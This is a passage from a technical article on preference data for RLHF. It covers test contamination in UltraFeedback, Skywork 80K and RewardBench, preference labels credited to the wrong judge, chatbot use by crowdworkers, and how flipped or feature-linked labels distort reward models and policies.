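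The list also mistakenly included Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, on the grounds that it had trained on binarized UltraFeedback, and meow, which descended from SOLAR. Another user pointed out that Upstage had used the Allen Institute's cleaned copy, and the list was corrected for both models. The model page, Upstage's *SOLAR 10.7B Instruct v1.0*, names the cleaned dataset and gives results from the same kind of contamination test that Hugging Face used. SOLAR's results were 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.70 for GSM8K, both below the warning level of 0.9.

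The SOLAR mistake is easy to make because "trained on UltraFeedback" could mean the original ratings, the faulty binarized set, Argilla's version or one of the cleaned copies, and only some of these contain the test questions. A model's link to UltraFeedback is a good reason to check it, but whether it is contaminated depends on the exact version used.

### Why contaminated models became parents

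Developers wanted a high place on the leaderboard, so they merged models that were already near the top. This spread the leak faster than picking parent models at random would have. A model's score reflects its ability, any inflation from leaked questions, and some luck, and choosing the highest scores favours all three. Contaminated models were therefore more likely to become parents. Their descendants kept some of the inflation, and the best-scoring descendants were chosen for the next round.

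A moderate leak on one test could move a model past several models trained without leaked questions. The leaderboard ranked models by their average over six tests, so ten extra points on TruthfulQA would raise the average by 1.7. In Upstage's results table, SOLAR was 1.6 points ahead of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model more than four times its size.

One participant in the discussion said that developers merged the top performers, sometimes fine-tuned the result on more contaminated data, and then merged those models again, over several rounds, until some merges had eight or more ancestors. Based on impressions from private testing, the same person guessed that go-bruins deserved a score of about 66 instead of 75. Nobody in the discussion measured the inflation, and some of it may have come from contamination with other benchmarks, since trinity-v1 scored 0.95 in a user's contamination test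 for GSM8K.

The flagged models' leaderboard rankings were unreliable, and developers were using those rankings to decide what to build on. Several users objected that the models were good, and they may well have been right. One called go-bruins the best model he had tried for fantasy role-play, and another preferred it for humour and emotional context. A leaked TruthfulQA question doesn't make a model worse at role-play, and merging may have made these models better all-round conversationalists.

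### Skywork 80K and RewardBench

The second well-documented case concerns tests for reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used one. Each item is a preference pair, like those in the training data, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the chosen answer higher. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the test has 2,985 prompts, many of them from older tests such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and LLMBar (a collection of deliberately tricky instructions).

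In October 2024, a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Skywork 80K set had the highest score on RewardBench. Around then, natolambert reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that the dataset shared many prompts with RewardBench. His script counted a prompt as a match if it shared any run of 7 to 13 consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt.

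The strongest match was a long prompt proposing a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, and its visible opening was identical in both places. The weakest matches are harder to interpret, since two unrelated coding exercises can easily share seven words of standard phrasing. The method also cannot detect questions shorter than seven words or thorough paraphrases.

The script found 673 matches on the RewardBench side, which would be 23% of the test. (It could count a prompt again for each part of the Skywork set where it found a match, so the true share may be lower.) They were spread unevenly:

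| Part of RewardBench | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coding, in six programming languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Requests the model should refuse | 65 |
| LLMBar | 36 |
| AlpacaEval | 32 |
| MT-Bench | 10 |

The coding figure probably overstates how many different exercises leaked. The six subsets contain the same exercises translated into different programming languages, and each had between 44 and 53 matches, so the matches may come from one group of about 50 exercises counted six times.

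Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, the report on the dataset and its models, ran the script on their own data and on two other popular collections:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

To produce version 0.2, the repaired dataset, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from one component, Magpie Ultra, which cut the number of matched training prompts by 4,957. They left the scattered matches in other components, which they considered probably harmless. Most of the overlapping pairs are gone from this "decontaminated" version, but the number of affected test prompts fell by only about a third, so the rest still have matches in the training data.

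### Where the matching prompts came from

Old test questions turned up in Magpie Ultra, even though a model had supposedly written all its prompts from scratch. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues the text with something a user might ask. Magpie Ultra used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for this. Lambert remarked that he would never have expected such a dataset to be contaminated.

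His best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and that the model was reproducing prompts it had memorized. This could have happened even if Meta had never trained on RewardBench, because LLMBar had taken some of its prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set, and RewardBench had then taken prompts from LLMBar. A model trained on Alpaca could later repeat those prompts.

Liu and colleagues say that the root cause remains unclear. Finding it would require searching Llama's training data, which Meta hasn't released. Whichever explanation is right, prompts written by a model may not be new, so generated data needs checking as much as scraped data does.

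### Scores before and after the repair

Liu and colleagues retrained both of their reward models on version 0.2. If the leak had been inflating the scores, they should have fallen. They rose slightly instead:

| Reward model | Data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
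| Gemma, 27B | 0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemma, 27B | 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The Reasoning column is the most informative because it covers mathematics and code, where nearly four fifths of the matches were. Both models improved there, and removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. The Preference 700K result supports the same conclusion. That dataset had more matched prompts than the Skywork set, yet the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it.

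Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the pairs helped because many of them expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. The script also compared only prompts, which is another reason not to expect a large benefit from training on the removed pairs. In a RewardBench coding item, the reward model has to tell a correct program from a buggy one. A training pair for the same exercise might contain two correct programs, ranked by style, and the model would learn very little from it about finding the bug.

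These are single training runs with differences of about half a point, so a large benefit from the leak is unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. There is no sign that the contamination put the Skywork model at the top of the ranking.

A dataset can also become fitted to a test without containing any of its questions, and this may matter more. According to the same report, Liu and colleagues filtered and extended their data further after release and reached 96.8 with the larger model. They held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to RewardBench. If developers try many mixtures and keep the one with the highest score, the data gradually adapts to the test. This is the same selection effect described for merged models, but applied to datasets instead of parent models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for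 RLHF* reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had come to be associated with *worse* results when developers used the models for training. Adaptation to the test is one possible explanation.

### RewardBench 2 and unseen prompts

The most direct remedy is to use new questions. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots and agreed to share. The safety prompts come from the existing CoCoNot collection, and the team wrote another 102 prompts by hand. They compared the prompts with twenty widely used language model tests and made sure that none overlapped. A reward model test that borrows questions from GSM8K, for example, will seem to predict GSM8K results partly because the two share questions.

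Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. RewardBench 2 was designed to be harder, and for most prompts the reward model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. The 20-point drop therefore does not measure how much contamination raised scores on the original test.

The Skywork models allow a better comparison. On RewardBench 2, the 27-billion-parameter model scores 75.8 when trained on version 0.1 and 75.3 when trained on version 0.2. If the old leak had given the version 0.1 model an advantage, that model should have done relatively worse on the new questions. It still scored half a point higher, which is further evidence that the leak had little effect on the scores.

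Training data has become cleaner as well. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the Tülu 3 preference mixture for 8-billion-parameter models against 17 tests. It found no contamination for GSM8K and 0.61% for TruthfulQA. The highest rate was 2.72%, for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

Malik and colleagues planned to release their new questions, since other researchers could hardly use the test otherwise. By June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) was using 500 RewardBench 2 items to develop instructions for AI judges and another 1,263 to test them. Splitting the items this way is sound practice, but the prompts are now in ordinary research use, and a future preference dataset could include them just as UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA.

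Searching for shared text catches only some of the test questions in training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes training problems that keep a test question's wording but change its numbers. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, notes that language models now make it effortless to paraphrase a prompt, and that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question may be enough to avoid a match. Wang suspected similar contamination in a later Skywork model, which had excellent scores and unreleased training data. A probe using the reasoning test JudgeBench suggested that the model had overfitted to the test's format.

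Fresh prompts also don't ensure that a benchmark predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69 all raised it to around 60. Three others, including the highest scorer of the 17, had RewardBench 2 scores between 69 and 73 but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, apparently because they had been built on a different base model from the policy's.

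For the longer term, Wang proposes keeping the test data of some benchmarks private and letting developers submit models for scoring. That would stop the questions from leaking into public datasets, although developers could still tune a model to the hidden test by submitting repeatedly. Test labels can also be wrong for the same reasons as training labels, and because outsiders couldn't read the test pairs, only the test's owner could find the mistakes.

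## Preferences credited to the wrong source

A preference dataset can have correct labels and no test questions and still come with a false description. Misattribution means recording the wrong judge, author, source or version for a piece of data, or a licence that the data's owners never gave. The nearest parallel is a misidentified cell line, where the cells may be healthy and the measurements accurate, but the cells aren't the ones named on the label. Training doesn't use the description, so a false one doesn't affect the training run. The harm comes when people reason from the description, for example by treating a dataset as evidence of what humans want.

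### GPT-4's verdicts described as human

Cui and colleagues disclosed that an AI judged the answers in UltraFeedback. Their table comparing it with other datasets gives the annotator as "AI" for UltraFeedback and "Human" for Anthropic's helpfulness data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) is more precise and lists who wrote the answers separately from who judged them. SHP, for example, has people in both roles.

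Other descriptions are less reliable. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) covers UltraFeedback under "Human Preference Alignment Datasets". It credits the scores in HelpSteer2 to human evaluators, then lists UltraFeedback's four aspects without naming a judge. *iREPO* (2024) proposes a training method and computes its "empirical human preferences" from UltraFeedback's scores. Afzali and colleagues list UltraFeedback under "Human" but state elsewhere in the same paper that GPT-4 assigned the scores.

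Model and dataset listings repeat the mistake. Featherless' *steven0226/qwen2.5-0.5b-dpo-ultrafeedback* (2026), a hosting company's page for a small model trained on the binarized set, says the model "directly optimizes for human preferences". The host may have written that text without consulting the model's maker. Baselight's *LLM Human Preference Data* catalogues a copy of the dataset from the data-science site Kaggle. The copy has "Human Preference" in its title, but a note underneath explains that GPT-4 stood in for people. The difference between GPT-4's preferences and people's matters a good deal here, because the uploader offered the copy as extra data for a competition to predict human votes on Chatbot Arena.

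Many papers credit the preferences correctly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies UltraFeedback and Nectar as AI-labelled datasets. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that training on UltraFeedback is distillation from more capable models, not learning directly from human feedback. Most of the errors look like loose wording. Writers usually describe the target of this kind of training as "human preferences", so they easily apply the term to the data as well.

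*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI feedback as biased whenever an AI judge's probability of preferring the first of two answers differs from people's. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 55% of the time and GPT-4 prefers it 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the answers is 0.20 for people and 0.85 for GPT-4. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels will tend towards 0.85, and more of those labels will only bring it closer. A smaller set of human labels could reveal the discrepancy, but only if the source of each label is recorded.

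### Annotators who use a chatbot

Dataset makers can also credit the wrong judge in good faith, because the people they pay may pass the work to a language model. Researchers have measured this on the two platforms where many of them recruit, with very different results:

| Period | Platform | Task | Workers | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarizing medical abstracts | 44 | 33–46% of summaries |
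| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarizing medical abstracts | 168 | 33–35% of summaries |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Privacy survey | 49 | Over 80% of workers |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Privacy survey | 50 | Under 10% of workers |
| December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | All kinds of studies | 408 | 1.00% of submissions |

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) give the earliest figure in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers a dollar per summary and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. It attributed 15 of the 46 new summaries to a model at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one. Keystroke logs showed that workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written.

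Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and then tried to discourage AI use among another 720 workers. Asking them not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had left clear traces of a chatbot, such as pasted bits of its web interface, admitted using one.

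The 2025 figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy and checked the browser logs for pasted text and similar signs of AI use. They could not confirm individual cases. On Prolific, they detected no AI use in a group they had simply asked to avoid it.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided much of this guesswork. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and matched them by time with 712,930 submissions. A model then classified the overlapping chats, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 submissions. Although 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it on only 7,100 submissions, and the rate did not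 rise over three years. The count leaves out the use of other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but it covers only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI more than the average worker.

The gap between 1% and a third is mostly due to differences between the tasks. Condensing a medical abstract is tedious for a person and trivial for a chatbot, while many Prolific studies take a few clicks. Preference labelling probably falls in between, since comparing two long answers takes real work but entering the label takes one click. None of these studies measures it separately. The newest evidence makes wholesale contamination unlikely for a dataset collected on Prolific, but the 2025 survey is a reason for serious doubt about one collected on Mechanical Turk, even though the survey's main comparison had only 49 people.

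The average rate of AI use can also mislead, because a few workers account for most of it. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A small team of preference annotators could easily include no heavy AI users, or one who labels thousands of pairs. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that preference labels use, but Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended text. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

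Some preference labels can't be credited to a single judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges the same guideline as its human annotators, minus the sentences about using language models. The annotators could apparently consult a model as well as search the web, so "human" is an incomplete description of their labels. A dataset can also record the wrong person as the annotator. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, because the work pays far more in Europe than in poorer countries. A dataset that claims to represent annotators from Germany may therefore partly represent people who bought German accounts.

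### Answers, prompts and versions under the wrong name

The Mechanical Turk summaries are the best-documented example of text credited to the wrong author. Anyone who had published them as human writing would have been wrong about at least a third of them, however good the summaries were. UltraFeedback has a milder problem, because Cui and colleagues added a randomly chosen principle to the model's instructions for each answer to make the answers more varied. The label "written by Falcon-40B-Instruct" is therefore true but incomplete on its own, and it could mislead someone studying how Falcon normally answers.

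Prompts lose their sources when one dataset absorbs another. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 popular training datasets and reconstruct what each was made from. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had never explicitly included that test, and the questions had come in through earlier datasets. The unexplained prompts in the Skywork set are similar, except that they came through a model instead of an earlier dataset.

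Version errors are easy to make because a dataset's name rarely changes between versions. *RRM* (2024) uses "UltraFeedback" for the full set of 340,025 pairs, which makes up nearly half of its training mixture, while many other papers use the same name for the binarized set, which is less than a fifth the size. Both uses are accurate, but results from the two are not based on the same data. The mistaken listing of SOLAR as contaminated, however, was an outright version error.

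### Missing and wrong licences

Granting a licence also implies a claim about the data's origin, since only someone with rights in the data can grant one. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, is the largest check of such claims. Lawyers and machine learning researchers audited 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, they gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, on Hugging Face and in papers, and looked for one that its creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They then sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required derived data to carry the same terms.

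Over 72% of the licences on the hosting sites were unspecified, a share the auditors reduced to 30% by checking the authors' statements. Where Hugging Face showed a licence, it fell into a different use category from the authors' own in 66% of the cases analysed, often a more permissive one.

These percentages are weak evidence about preference data in particular, because five very large collections, mostly of conventional language tasks, supply about 1,700 of the 1,858 datasets. HH-RLHF counts as one dataset and SHP as 18, one for each Reddit forum it draws on. UltraFeedback was too new to be in the audit.

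A correct licence entry can still leave out where a dataset's ratings came from. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lists UltraFeedback under the permissive MIT licence and, on a separate line, GPT-4 under OpenAI's terms of use. The MIT entry doesn't mention that GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's ratings and some of its answers. Mahari and colleagues leave open the legal question of whether OpenAI's terms bind later users of data like this. The conflict is plainer for the coding model WizardCoder, they note, because its makers licensed it for commercial use after training it on OpenAI data that did not allow this.

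The audit also produced the Data Provenance Explorer, a public tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence and origin and generate a summary of the mixture they choose. Good records still haven't become standard. In 2026, Li and colleagues found provenance information scattered across papers, project pages and blog posts, which often used informal nicknames instead of dataset names.

### Nurses and a model imitating nurses

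Suppose 50 nurses compare answers to patients' questions and produce a file of 10,000 preference pairs. A language model is then instructed to label the same pairs as a nurse would. By coincidence, it produces an identical file, and someone swaps the two.

If two files contain the same preferences but credit them to different sources, any result that depends only on the contents will be the same for both. With the same settings, a reward model trained on either file will have the same weights, get the same test scores and make the same mistakes. If 60% of the chosen answers in one file are the longer ones, the same is true of the other. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous dose in a chosen answer in one file, the other file contains it too.

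If preferences credited to nurses came from a model imitating them, the dataset alone cannot support a claim such as "Nurses prefer answers that ask about allergies first." That claim also needs separate evidence that the model imitates nurses well, which the dataset cannot provide because it contains only the model's preferences. Agreement across the model's runs is also weaker evidence than agreement among nurses. When 45 of 50 nurses reject an answer, they draw on 45 people's separate experience, whereas a single misconception could explain why the model rejects it in 45 of 50 runs.

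Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a way to sort these cases by the annotator's role. In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's standards to more cases than the developer has time for. Replacing a human's labels with a model's is then harmless, because the developer can check the labels directly and overrule any of them. When annotators serve as evidence, their labels count because of what they know, so a model's labels need a separate reason to be trusted.

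Coyne also allows for authority, where annotators' choices count because of who they are, as a jury's verdict does. A model's labels substituted for the nurses' lack this authority, however well the model imitates them, because nobody gave it standing to decide. The nurses don't automatically have that standing either. On Coyne's account, they would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by their choices. Even an accurate record that nurses gave the labels doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect genuine preferences, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people can answer without having a genuine preference.

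### Whether only the quality of the labels matters

A developer who only wants a better chatbot can reasonably care more about how good the labels are than about who made them, and some evidence supports this view. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 59.2% on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 60.2% for models trained on human labels. Models trained on a mixture in which people labelled only the 6 to 7% of pairs where their help was most useful did better than models trained on fully human labels. In the Prolific summarization study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the human ones.

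But the source sometimes predicts the quality. On HH-RLHF, the same comparison gave win rates of 49.2% for AI labels and 55.7% for human labels. An average score can also hide a loss of variety. The model-written summaries were much more similar to one another than the human ones were (similarity scores of 45.6% and 27.1%), which matters if the purpose was to learn how people differ.

The reply also assumes that quality can be measured without knowing the source. That is often true of a sum or a computer program, but preferences are different. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that they typically have no "true label", so quality has to be measured against the people the labels are meant to represent. Cui and colleagues could check GPT-4's judgments because they had verdicts from three students to compare them with. If the students had secretly taken their verdicts from GPT-4, the agreement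 would have been higher but would not have been evidence of what people prefer.

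## How an error passes from the data to a reward model and a policy

Crediting preferences to the wrong judge does not affect training, but a wrong label trains the model toward the worse answer. One wrong label among 60,000 makes no visible difference. Even thousands may have little effect if they are scattered at random, but a few hundred can reverse what a model learns about one kind of answer if they all concern that kind.

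### Random errors shrink a preference

Suppose the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fraction ε of all labels flip regardless of what the answers contain. Rearranging the formula from Xu and colleagues gives the probability that A appears in the data as the chosen answer:

p′ = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. A reward model trained on enough such records learns 0.74, because nothing in the data shows that p is 0.9. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the gap between the scores of A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

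The gap keeps its sign, though. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

and the factor 1 − 2ε is positive whenever fewer than half the labels flip. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, just by a smaller margin.

Training settles at a reward gap of 1.05 between A and B because labels favouring A widen the gap and labels favouring B narrow it. The strength of each label's effect equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite result. At this gap, that strength is 0.26 for a label favouring A and 0.74 for a label favouring B. Since 74 of every 100 labels favour A and 26 favour B, the effects cancel (74 × 0.26 = 26 × 0.74).

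*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pairs whose labels most contradict the model also influence its training most, and that these often include mislabelled ones. Wang's team trained a reward model on a single pair with a known winner and flipped some of the labels. The model's learned probability that the winner is better settled near 80% with 20% of the labels flipped, and near 60% with 40% flipped. The paper proves that DPO reaches the same probabilities.

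Flipped labels shrink the reward gap between two answers most when the preference is clear. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24 when 60% of people prefer one answer, and from 4.60 to 1.35 when 99% do. The gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the real preference. The reward model therefore scores an answer that nearly everyone rejects only a little below one that most people reject.

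### Errors tied to a feature can reverse it

Now suppose the flips are concentrated in pairs where the two answers are equally good except that one cites a source that doesn't exist. The judge prefers the honest answer 90% of the time, but a labelling fault flips the labels on 80% of these pairs and no others. The same formula gives p′ = −0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.26, and the gap becomes −1.05, so the reward model scores the answer with the invented citation higher. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of 0.26 more precise.

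An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. Suppose the citation pairs make up 1% of the data, and the judge also prefers the better answer 90% of the time in the other pairs. A sound reward model agrees with 90.0% of new, correctly recorded judgments. The faulty one agrees with 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 10%, or 89.2%. On a test of 2,000 pairs, chance alone can move a score by more than a point.

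The problem is worse when developers test on a randomly set-aside part of the same dataset, as they usually do. The set-aside citation pairs contain the same flips, so 74% of their labels favour the invented source. On this test the faulty model scores 89.8% and the sound one 89.4%, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the faulty one.

Flips can change which answer scores higher even when they affect fewer than half of the pairs, because real answers differ in several ways at once. If 30% of the citation pairs flip, the value of honesty drops from 2.20 points to 0.66. Suppose that extra detail is worth 1 point. A short honest answer that used to beat a detailed one with a fake source by 1.20 points now loses by 0.34.

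The UltraFeedback score bug concentrated its errors in this way, by giving false scores of 10 to the answers that GPT-4 had rated lowest. It could have taught a reward model to prefer an empty answer to a real one, for example, if too few other pairs correctly rejected an empty answer. Argilla's count of false 10s does not include the number of such pairs.

### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the penalty on a policy's drift is usually a weight b times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The policy that best balances this penalty against the score has a known form. It takes the starting probability of each answer y, written π₀(y), and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the score:

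π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b)

For two answers that start out equally likely, only the factors matter, and their ratio is exp((r(A) − r(B))/b). Since exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the preference odds in the data, the policy's odds are those preference odds raised to the power 1/b. With b = 0.5 the policy squares them. A judge who prefers the good answer 90% of the time, or 9 to 1, produces these results:

| Labels flipped | Good answer chosen in the data | Reward gap | Policy's odds for the good answer | Policy gives the good answer |
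|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 21 to 1 | 95.4% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 8.1 to 1 | 89.0% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 3.8 to 1 | 79.0% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.9 to 1 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 26% | −1.05 | 1 to 8.1 | 11.0% |

The last column falls faster as the percentage of flips rises: by 3 points from 0% to 10%, and by 16 points from 40% to 50%.

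Weakening the penalty partly remedies random errors. When 20% of the labels are flipped at random, lowering b to 0.24 restores the odds to 81 to 1, at least for preferences of this strength. The same change worsens the effect of a reversed feature, because the policy's odds for the bad answer also rise to 81 to 1.

A feature can also be much more common in the policy's answers than in the data. If a starting model invents a source in 1% of its answers, and its answers are otherwise equally good, clean data would reduce that rate to about 0.01%. With the reversed feature, the rate rises to 7.6% at b = 0.5 and 99.7% at b = 0.1. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and answers are never otherwise equal, so the exact figures would differ in practice. But the example shows how 1% of the pairs could affect most of what a policy writes.

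In theory, DPO has the same optimum, with its own constant in place of b. In practice, each pair appears in the data once, with one label, so neither method has a 74-to-26 split of votes to learn from. The model has to pool evidence across pairs that it represents similarly, and how well it does this has to be measured experimentally.

### Experiments with flipped labels

The standard experiment is to flip labels on purpose and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a small, 770-million-parameter policy for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model labelled four pairs of them. The researchers corrupted the labels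 at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the policy with DPO at β = 0.5, and measured how often the reward model scored its answers above the starting model's.

The results followed roughly the same pattern as the last column of the table. Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A policy trained on data with 45% of the labels wrong still beat the model it started from more often than not, and training made the policy worse only when the flip rate reached 50%.

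Results from Shen and colleagues in the same year seem more reassuring. They trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most kept over 90%. Those trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95%.

Those percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The base 7-billion-parameter model did worst, keeping 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was around 65%, it fell to about 51%, barely better than chance.

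Most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, so it doesn't change unless the gap between the scores changes sign. A policy also depends on the size of the gap. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the gaps shrank and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 without crossing it. This made the models better calibrated. For UltraFeedback, the average difference between confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models had been overconfident.

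Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same data, with more recent models. For the reward models, a starting model wrote 20 answers, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the starting model's default answer. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained policy with the starting model. These are the win rates, in percent, with the share of added flips at the top:

| Base model and data | Reward model, 0% | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% | 20% | 40% |
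|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3B, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

Flipping 20% of the labels cost the reward models 4.4 points on average and DPO 7.1. That is roughly what one would expect, since picking the best of 20 answers uses only the order of the scores. The next 20% cost both about 10 points. In one case the reward model's pick lost to the default answer more often than it won. (The columns headed 0% are not free of errors, because the original labels contain some. If a fifth were already wrong, flipping another 40% at random would bring the total to 44%.)

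Even training methods designed for noisy labels can suffer from label errors. In August 2026 Cho and colleagues used six such variants of DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with some labels flipped, and compared each with plain DPO trained on unflipped data. Four of the variants won between 47% and 52% of comparisons when 5% of labels were flipped, but between 27% and 39% when 30% were flipped. The other two, including the team's own, stayed above 50% at every flip rate tested. The test had only 80 questions, and the team's method did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, so small differences are not meaningful, but a 20-point fall in one of the weaker variants is hard to attribute to chance.

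### Errors on close pairs

Mistakes in real data are more likely when two answers are nearly equal, and two of the three error types that Gao and colleagues tested follow this pattern. In one, flips are more likely when the true scores are closer. At the setting that produced 20% flips for summaries, a pair with a gap of 0.2 would flip 44% of the time and a pair with a gap of 3 about 3% of the time. The other adds a random amount to each score before comparing them, to imitate an imprecise judge.

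The three types of error did about the same harm at equal rates, although errors on close pairs ought to do less, because the worse of two similar answers is only slightly worse. The effects may have been similar because all the answers came from the same small model and most pairs were close, which would limit how much the effects could differ.

The finding that the rate of errors matters, and not their type, applies only to errors that leave the better answer more likely to win. All three types do this in every pair, until the labels become pure chance. None of them ties the flips to a feature of the text, so none can make the worse answer the more likely winner.

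Cho and colleagues also corrupted hard pairs, but only to check how their method responded. The method gives each pair weights for being correct, flipped or tied. As corruption rose from 5% to 30%, the total weight on "flipped" rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The method therefore responded to the added errors, but even at 5% the weight on "flipped" was far higher than the share of labels the team had flipped. The test did not measure the errors' effect on the policy.

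Ties gave a clearer result. The team replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, which made their labels arbitrary. Their method's lead over plain DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 points to 18.5. Labels that record no preference apparently still harm DPO, presumably because training still pushes the model to favor one of two equally rated answers.

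### Uneven errors under reinforcement learning

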